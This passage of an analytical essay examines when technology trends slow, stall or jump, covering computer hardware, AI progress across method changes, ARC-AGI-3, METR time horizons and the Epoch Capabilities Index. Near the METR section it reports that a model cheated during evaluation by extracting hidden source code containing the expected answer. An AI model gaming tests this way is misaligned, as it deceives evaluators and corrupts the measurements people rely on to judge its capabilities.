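Manufacturers responded by holding clock speed nearly constant. In the sixth edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson put its growth at almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003 and less than 2% a year since. MIRI notes that the number of transistors on a chip kept rising exponentially, because manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

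Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* included a chart projecting that clock speeds would keep rising until 2016. MIRI traced his projection to the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's road map and found that actual growth fell well short of it. The road maps of those years projected chips running at nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016, but processors on sale that year ran at a little over 4. This is a useful test of the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers had a shared, published target for clock speed, just as they had for transistor size, and missed it by a factor of about seven.

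Whether the forecasting method had failed, or only the metric, depends on what people wanted from their computers. *moores law over 125 years* (steve.blog, 2023) argues that customers buy computation, and MIRI found that calculations per dollar were still growing exponentially when it extended Koh and Magee's series past 2004. Someone who tracked calculations per dollar would hardly have noticed that clock speeds had stalled.

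People who needed a single program to run faster did notice the slowdown. Many programs consist of steps that have to wait for each other, so extra processors help them little. Hennessy and Patterson's figures for the performance of a single processor, measured on standard programs, show growth of 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% a year until 2015 and only 3.5% a year after that. Running dependent steps quickly is also a function, and its trend almost stopped, although the trend continued for work that a programmer can divide among many processors.

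Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) brought the price series closer to the present in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*. They studied 470 graphics processors (chips that do many simple calculations in parallel) released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. This is growth of 32% a year, close to the 30.9% that Koh and Magee estimated for 1890–2004.

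Growth of 32% a year is much slower than in the decade just before. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost of computing falls by 46% a year from 1995, so a dollar bought 85% more calculation each year. Over ten years, that rate multiplies performance by about 475, compared with 16 for growth of 32%. The two studies measure different machines in different ways, so some of the gap may not be real. But a forecaster in 2006 who extended the latest decade's trend would probably have been too high by a factor of ten or more, while one who used the average for the whole century would have been about right. The slowdown also weakens the case for a doubling time that keeps shrinking smoothly.

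### Memory and disks

The chips in a computer's main memory (DRAM) store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. Smaller cells have more difficulty holding enough charge to be read reliably. MIRI quotes Hennessy and Patterson on how growth in chip capacity slowed. For twenty years manufacturers quadrupled capacity every three years. From 1998 they only doubled it every two years, because the cells had become hard to make, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it just once.

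The fall in prices slowed a little later. AI Impacts, a research group, found in *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020) that the price fell tenfold every five years on average between 1957 and 2020, but that at the pace after 2010, a tenfold drop would take about fourteen years. MIRI found a similar slowdown for SRAM, the faster and more expensive memory inside processors. Its cost dropped steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990.

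The trend in disk storage seemed more likely to last. The Technium gives Kryder's law as a steady 40% annual increase in storage per dollar. The law's namesake, Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, expected flash memory chips to "hit a barrier well before hard drives do". In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and prices rose. MIRI found that prices were still comparatively flat in 2014 and attributed this to the floods.

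Floods can explain a jump in disk prices, but not a lasting slowdown in their decline. The online storage company Backblaze, which buys disks by the thousand, paid about 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and about 1.4 cents in 2022, according to its report *The Cost of Hard Drives Over Time*. If storage per dollar had grown by 40% a year, the 2022 price would have been about 0.14 cents. Disk makers were struggling to shrink the magnetic grains that hold data, because ordinary heat can flip grains that are small enough. The main remedy, which uses a laser to write on more stable grains, took about two decades to reach large-scale production. Meanwhile, flash makers got past their own barrier by stacking memory cells in layers.

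The table converts these changes into annual growth.

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Almost 40%, 1986–2003 | Under 2%, from 2003 |
| Performance of a single processor | 52%, 1986–2003 | 23%, 2003–11; 12%, 2011–15; 3.5% after 2015 |
| DRAM capacity per chip | 59%, until 1998 | 41%, 1998–2006; 19%, 2006–10 |
| DRAM capacity per dollar | 58%, average for 1957–2020 | 18%, 2010–20 |
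| Disk capacity per dollar | 40%, the rate in Kryder's law | 17%, 2009–22 |

Of these, only clock speed came close to stopping all at once. The others kept improving exponentially but at a lower rate, sometimes after several slowdowns. A forecaster who updated the rate every few years would have made moderate errors, while one who extended the old rate for twenty years would have made enormous ones. If memory per dollar grows 58% a year, a dollar buys about 100 times as much memory after a decade, compared with about five times as much at 18%.

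### Steps instead of curves

A slowdown can also be a pause. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined the performance of 14 technologies in four markets: computer storage, monitors, printers and data transmission. They found that performance tended to improve in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps, rather than along the single S-curve of the usual account. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once and others never crossed, whereas the usual account has a new technology start below the old one, cross it once and end above it.

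This makes S-curves harder to use, because several flat years in a row look like the approach to a ceiling. It also makes it harder to identify which technology will replace the current one. If rival technologies can overtake each other more than once, one that a forecaster has written off may retake the lead.

The staircase is compatible with the smooth trends of Koh and Magee, who looked at whole functions over a century or so. Suppose a metric triples once every six years and stays flat in between. It grows 20% a year in the long run, and over sixty years its ten steps would lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. But a forecaster with only five yearly changes would estimate growth of about 25% a year if those changes included a jump, and zero if they did not. The record has to cover several jumps before its average is a good estimate of long-run growth. Some of the steps in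 Sood and Tellis's data may also come from when companies release products, since a printer's resolution tends to stay the same until a new range of models replaces the old one.

### Four causes and their early signs

These cases can help show why trends slow or stop and whether anyone could have known in advance. They can't show how often this happens, because all of them were chosen for having slowed or stopped. Some trends had more than one cause, and some causes were easier to see beforehand than others.

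**A physical limit with no successor technology** slowed progress in single processors and DRAM, and in petrol refining before them. Anyone who extended two trends together could see the limits on chips several years ahead. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel told a conference of chip engineers that, if current trends continued, processors would give off as much heat for their area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as the surface of the Sun by 2015. Ayres had proposed this kind of contradiction between extrapolations as a warning sign, and here it worked. It showed that at least one trend had to change, but not which one, and engineers might have found a way to keep lowering the voltage. A forecaster therefore also had to check whether a replacement was on sale, or at least working in a laboratory. Nothing matched DRAM's combination of speed and price. The slowdown of 1998 was also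 a warning of the larger one that followed.

Aircraft speed is the clearest example of a trend that stopped because nobody would pay for a successor. The signs were economic and political, so the speed records did not show them. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, *Air Transport History and a Glimpse into the Future*, Raymond (1968) warned that the public's growing irritation with noise, heavy traffic and delays would affect what came next. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

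Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would fund the next generation of fast aircraft. This is easier to say now. In the late 1960s the British and French governments were paying for Concorde and airlines had taken options on more than seventy, though in the end only two bought it. For a trend whose causes are a mystery, the same post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version it uses, the chance that a trend which has run for a years ends within the next s years is

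s / (a + s)

By 1960 aeroplanes had been getting faster for 57 years. Based on that duration alone, the chance of the trend ending by 1976 was 16/73, or 22%. That was a sensible estimate, but people who extended the speed curve were nearly certain it would continue. A forecaster who also looked at who was paying for faster aeroplanes, and why, could have raised the estimate.

Clock speed failed as a metric because it was tied to a device. A forecaster could have seen the problem before any slowdown by asking whether users would notice if clock speed stopped rising while their work still got done faster. But the forecaster has to change the metric before it stalls, because otherwise no forecast could ever fail. Kurzweil usually emphasised calculations per dollar, which kept growing, and he chose that measure before clock speeds stalled. However, he also wrote that "every aspect" of information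 technology was growing exponentially, and the records for clock speed and DRAM show that this is false.

A performance trend can stop because users no longer value the metric. Engine power per dollar stalled after buyers began to want quieter and cleaner cars, and camera makers shifted their focus away from pixel count. The sign of this change is that people pay more for a product that scores worse on the metric. In the early 2010s, laptop buyers chose flash over disks at several times the price per gigabyte because flash was faster and survived being dropped.

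## AI's record across changes of method

AI researchers have scored programs on some tasks for long enough to see what happened when the method changed. These scores are relevant to the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that if language models stop improving, a new paradigm will most likely start where they stopped and continue at the same rate. The post dates modern deep learning to about 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017. Chess, Go, image labelling, speech transcription and text prediction all have records from before and after at least one such change.

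### Two surveys of sudden progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, and that most improvement was incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. She judged smoothness by eye from the graphs and set no threshold for what counted as a break.

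Progress also looked smoother when measured across more problems. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, improved by 5–15% a year in competitions. But one such problem took half an hour to solve in 1994 and a tenth of a second in 1996, after the introduction of a new kind of solver that avoided repeating dead ends. A researcher later chose that example to illustrate fast progress, so it is not typical.

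AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, used a numerical definition. If a metric goes from y₀ in year t₀ to y₁ in year t₁, and its past rate of progress was r a year, the size of the break in years is

d = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

If a metric had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The break is therefore 95 years. AI Impacts called breaks of at least ten years substantial and breaks of at least 100 years large. It called a break robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

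AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial break in 20 of them and a large, robust one in 12. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so they treat these shares as a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on the forum LessWrong, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts collection, chess and image recognition, had a break equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

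Two properties of this definition matter for AI. Because r is in the denominator, the same advance counts as a far larger break if it follows slow progress. With a past rate of 0.2 units a year instead of two, the break in the example would be 995 years. The definition also measures only single jumps, so a trend can become several times steeper without counting as a break.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record. Programs receive Elo ratings, which depend on their results against each other. A program rated d points above its opponent should score

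1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game on average, with a draw worth half a point. A 50-point advantage gives an expected score of 57%.

According to Grace, the best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over the four decades before 2013. This period includes most of the two "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. Historians usually date them to 1974–80 and roughly 1987–2000. Neither winter is clearly visible in the ratings. The evidence is better for the later one, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list shows fairly smooth growth from 1985 to 2007, whereas ratings from the 1970s are estimates from scattered sources.

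But chess is a weak test of whether AI progress can survive a loss of funding. One person could write a leading chess program, and faster computers improved its play even when the program stayed the same. Grace cites an older estimate that a sixfold increase in speed let a program look one move further ahead, which added about 200 points to the rating of programs between 1,400 and 2,000. On those figures, each doubling of speed added about 77 points, so computers that doubled in speed every two years would have added almost 40 points a year. The gains were smaller for stronger programs, and Grace attributes about half of the long-run improvement to hardware.

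*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed 49–94% of the improvement to computing power. It also found that performance rose linearly as computing power rose exponentially. The chess trend was therefore steady partly because computing power grew steadily, even during AI winters.

The Swedish list contains one jump, in 2008, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts at four years of progress. The testers had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings then barely rose until 2012. Progress later resumed, but in 2013 a forecaster could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a plateau. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress or more between 1984 and 2018.

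The leading chess programs changed method in 2020. Until then, most of them judged a position with rules that people had written and tuned, such as how much a knight is worth or how exposed the king is. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the strongest free program, added a small neural network to judge positions. In their own tests, this raised its rating by about 90 points, slightly less than two years' progress at the old rate. By the developers' figures, the two major releases between April 2022 and September 2024 together raised its rating by up to 96 more points, or about 40 a year.

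That later rate depends on how testers choose the starting positions. Programs are now so strong that almost every game from the normal starting position ends in a draw, which narrows the gaps between their ratings. Developers therefore test from positions that favour one side. From the normal position, the same improvements would look much smaller, and a forecaster might think progress had nearly stopped.

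### Go

Go players of different strengths even out a game by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start, and one stone equals about one amateur rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Results from a prize challenge that ran until 2000 show a slightly lower rate and uneven progress. The head start the best program needed dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change during another three-year period.

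In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search to play Go. A program using this method plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that have been doing well. Programs on a popular Go server improved by about one stone a year between 2006 and 2012, so the old trend seems to have persisted through this change. The comparison is rough, because few programs had reliable ratings before they began to play on that server.

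The Go program Crazy Stone beat veteran professionals in March 2013 and March 2014 after being given a head start of four stones. If programs had then improved by one stone a year, they would have played professionals on equal terms in about 2017 or 2018. When *Wired* asked Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, in 2014, he guessed "maybe ten years". AlphaGo, which Google's DeepMind had built by adding deep neural networks to tree search, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. The date extrapolated from Crazy Stone's results was therefore a year or two too late, and Coulom's guess was about eight years too late.

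The trend still did not predict how quickly programs would improve once the method changed. DeepMind's published ratings put Crazy Stone at 1,929 Elo points in 2015, the strongest AlphaGo of that year at 3,140, and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 in 2017. DeepMind equated one amateur rank with about 230 points. At the earlier pace of about one rank a year, AlphaGo's 2015 lead over Crazy Stone equalled about five years of progress, and AlphaGo Zero's lead in 2017 equalled about fourteen.

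Measured in stones, the change looks much smaller. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, beat the top-ranked Ke Jie after giving him a head start of two stones. In just under four years, programs had gone from needing four stones against professionals to giving at least two, a gain of about 1.6 stones a year. The opponents differed in strength, and Fine Art might have won after giving more stones, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, a forecast in stones would have been wrong by a few years' progress, compared with twelve years' progress for a forecast in Elo points.

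Money and hardware also contributed to the jump. Earlier Go programs mostly came from individuals, pairs and university teams, whereas the strongest AlphaGo of 2015 ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. But Grace reports that doubling a Go program's computing power added only about 100 rating points, and less for stronger programs. Crazy Stone would have needed at least twelve doublings, or 4,000 times the computing power, to catch up with AlphaGo through hardware alone.

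### Labelling images

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, asked programs to label photographs. Its main score was how often a program's five best guesses left out the correct label. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, got 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. Every other team's error was still above 25%.

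AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet's result was three years ahead of the earlier trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead in its logarithm and six in its reciprocal. None of these figures is reliable, because the earlier trend consists of two points. No program could have been ten years ahead on the raw error rate. The rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, so being ten years ahead would have required a fall of 26.4 points, and a perfect program could have reduced it by only 25.8.

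The larger change was in how fast the error rate fell. It fell by 9% between 2010 and 2011, by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and then by an average of 33% a year until 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%. Had it kept falling by 9% a year, it would have been about 15% in 2017, nearly seven times the actual figure. Under the investigation's definition, this change is not a break.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this type of network, wrote in a 2013 email reproduced by Grace that the result had "stunned" the whole computer vision community. He called the method "my good old convolutional net" and credited the result largely to a very efficient program for graphics chips that let the team train a network in about a week on one machine. Convolutional networks had existed since the last century, but they hardly affected the best results until chips became fast enough.

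### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition is the clearest case of a stall. Researchers measure the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. IBM reports that its error rate on conversational speech fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004, or about 11% a year. Published results then improved little until about 2011. The US government programme that had paid for much of the work ended in the mid-2000s, so the stall probably had financial as well as technical causes.

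Specialists thought they were near a limit. Grace cites the speech researcher Roger K. Moore, who said in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech seemed to be approaching a floor of 20–50%. She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that software for vision and language tended to level off "considerably below human abilities" and then improve extremely slowly. Davis allowed for exceptions and described the methods of the time fairly. But he and Moore were judging the limits of methods that deep learning was already replacing.

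In 2011, Microsoft researchers replaced part of a standard speech recognition system with a deep network. With the same training data, the error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. IBM reduced the error rate on this test to 8% in 2015 and 5.5% in 2017, close to the rate for professional transcribers. From 2011 to 2017, the error rate fell by an average of about 16% a year.

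Deep learning arrived too late to return speech recognition to its old trend by 2017. If the error rate had kept falling by 11% a year after 2004, it would have reached about 3.4% by then. The gap between that figure and the actual rate is approximate because the recordings used in the 1990s varied. A series of S-curves, one for each method, would produce such a gap if one method arrived late and the later ones were delayed too. A forecaster who extended the old trend in 2004 would have been too optimistic until at least 2017, while one who expected the plateau to continue in 2010 would soon have been much too pessimistic.

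### Predicting text

Language models have a record of their own from before they became useful as chatbots. The standard metric was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words in a test passage and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

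Before transformers, the best language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier ones. A transformer can use all the earlier words in a passage directly, and engineers can train it on many words in parallel. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a standard recurrent network had a perplexity (lower is better) of 48.7 at the end of 2016, and an improved one reached 29.2 in March 2018. At that pace, perplexity would have fallen to about 21 in January 2019 and 16 in September. The best published transformers scored 18.3 and 10.8 in those months.

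The trend therefore persisted and then sped up, though fifteen months is a short period to extrapolate from. Nvidia's September 2019 model was also about thirty times the size of the January model, so its score reflects scale as well as a new method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), and estimated that the transformer saved as much computing as nearly two years of ordinary improvement in algorithms. This is a large gain for one invention, but modest compared with what deep learning did for image recognition.

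Perplexity changes smoothly partly because it averages over many thousands of words, most of them ordinary. This averaging also makes it a poor guide to what a model can do. A forecaster in 2017 could have predicted the perplexity of 2019 models fairly well without any idea whether a model with that score could answer questions or write a program.

### ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that started near zero

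In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with no trend to extrapolate. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives launch scores of 0.1% to 0.5% for the leading models. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%.

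ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% on the two setups. The best score rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

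The scoring formula explains part of this. For each level that a model completes, its score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Testers also stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. The table shows an imaginary model that improves by one level and one multiple of the human baseline at each step.

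| Levels completed, out of five | Actions used, compared with people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as many | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3 times | 4.4% |
| 4 | 2 times | 17% |
| 5 | The same | 100% |

Steady improvement in both respects would therefore appear as scores that stay near zero and then jump. Recordings of the early attempts contained information missing from the scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 scored 0.15%, even though it understood and completed the first level and discovered the new rule of the second, which it then failed to use.

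However, the real models improved less evenly than the imaginary one. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize called it "a noticeable step-function change".

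Scores also depended on the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the original setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older history raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize later began using an adapted setup of this kind alongside its own. The low scores of the spring partly measured how well models could play without their earlier reasoning.

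AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves out jumps when a metric first rises from zero, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a case. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a new benchmark will often start near zero whatever the underlying trend. A forecaster in March 2026 would have done better to look at the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and ARC Prize lists a score of 92.5% by July 2026. That history suggested that models might master ARC-AGI-3's games within a year or two, but not that they would do so in about six months on the adapted setup.

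### Which trends persisted

ARC-AGI-3 does not test what happens when a paradigm changes. It has no usable earlier trend, and ARC Prize attributes Astra's result to better working notes and models of each game, not to a new kind of system. The other tasks give six cases, two of them from Go.

| Task and metric | Change of method | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo | Neural evaluation, 2020 | About 50 points a year | About 90 points at once, then up to 40 a year | Persisted |
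| Go, stones | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | Slightly under 1 a year | About 1 a year | Persisted, on poor data |
| Go, Elo | Deep networks, 2015 | About 230 points a year | About 1,600 a year for two years | Jumped |
| ImageNet, error rate | Deep networks, 2012 | Down 9% in one year | Down 36% in one year, then 33% a year | Steepened |
| Conversational speech, word error rate | Deep networks, 2011 | Down 11% a year, then nearly flat from 2004 | Down 16% a year | Stalled, then resumed |
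| WikiText-103, perplexity | Transformers, 2018 | Down 34% a year | Down 48% a year | Persisted, somewhat faster |

Of the six trends, three persisted, one jumped, one steepened and one stalled for about seven years before it resumed. Astral Codex Ten's prediction that a new paradigm continues at the old rate fits the three that persisted reasonably well. In the other three, progress was faster after the change of method than just before it, so forecasts made just before the change were too low. Only in speech recognition were earlier forecasts also much too high, because of the wait for a new method.

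The table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Deep learning drove four of the changes, and the transformer is itself a form of deep learning, so the table mostly shows one very successful paradigm spreading from task to task. The sample is also biased towards successes, as the older records are, since these tasks are well known partly because AI became good at them.

The choice of metric explains some of the differences. Grace points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. The choice matters a lot in Go, where the same programs were about twelve years ahead of trend in Elo points but only a few years ahead in stones. But it does not explain the change in image recognition, where progress became much faster on all three versions of the error rate. It does not explain the stall in speech recognition either, because an error rate that stops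 falling is flat on any scale.

How each method used computing power may better explain why some changes of method affected the rate of progress more than others. Chess programs and language models were already improving with faster computers before their methods changed, and the new methods made somewhat better use of them. The older image programs gained much less from extra computing power, and AlexNet was the first entry to make full use of graphics chips on the task. If this explanation is right, a new method changes the rate of progress most when the old one has stopped benefiting from a growing input such as computing power, but six cases are too few to establish that.

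## Measures of general AI capability

Elo ratings and error rates each cover a single task, and they are of little use to forecasters once programs have mastered it. Forecasting AI in general requires a measure that covers many tasks and can still distinguish between the best models years later. Two such measures have records long enough to extrapolate. The non-profit METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index.

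### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

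Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, which comes to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and about a tenth of h when β is 0.6.

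The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance at a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

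From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to this record, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Growth since 2024 has been faster, but the estimated rate depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

The long-run and recent growth rates give very different forecasts, even over a single year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. From there, the horizon would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 110 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

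In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted growth close to the slower rate. Her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written with ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at nearly all the tasks, so the data hardly constrain the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

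METR's published task set can no longer reliably measure the best models. In May 2026 METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page had no newer results in early October. Cheating also makes models harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

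METR has since started to extend its measurements. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

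The doubling time is better established than the horizons. If METR's human timings were all too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. No one has tested whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating growth.

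### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks soon stop being informative, because models score close to 100% within months or years. To join many of them into one long series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

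C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Examiners use similar formulas from item response theory to compare candidates who answered different questions.

Scores from models tested on several benchmarks show how far apart those benchmarks are in difficulty. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks, and that model A scores 90% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one. The formula puts A 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and 1.4 units below that of the harder one, so the two benchmarks are 3.6 units apart. Model B was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 60%, which puts it 0.4 units above that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 1.8 units more capable than A and should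 score about 98% on the easier benchmark.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Although they used no information about dates, the estimated capability of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line, at about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI uses the same method for its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which it keeps up to date.

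The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every α is halved. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of everyday reasoning. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A rise of 0.55 units on the first scale is about 13 points on the ECI.

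Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists a score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. That is a rise of 20 points, so a forecast that extended the trend found by Ho and colleagues would have been about seven points too low.

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's horizons. The best fit was

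horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because C is in the exponent, a steady yearly gain in capability corresponds to a steady doubling time. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means a doubling about every four months. The same progress therefore looks like a straight line on one chart and an explosion on the other. If the formula still held at an ECI of 174, the horizon would be somewhere around a hundred hours, but METR's published tasks can't confirm or rule out a figure that high.

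Unlike Koh and Magee's metrics, these two measures don't divide performance by an input. A developer can raise both by spending more on training or by letting a model work for longer, so part of their rise reflects larger budgets.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. But those figures only describe past data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether accelerating curves also make better predictions.

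Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs.

| Curve | Formula for the metric at time t |
|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models |
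| Piecewise linear | One straight line, or a line with one bend if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale, any curve that bends upwards there represents growth faster than exponential.

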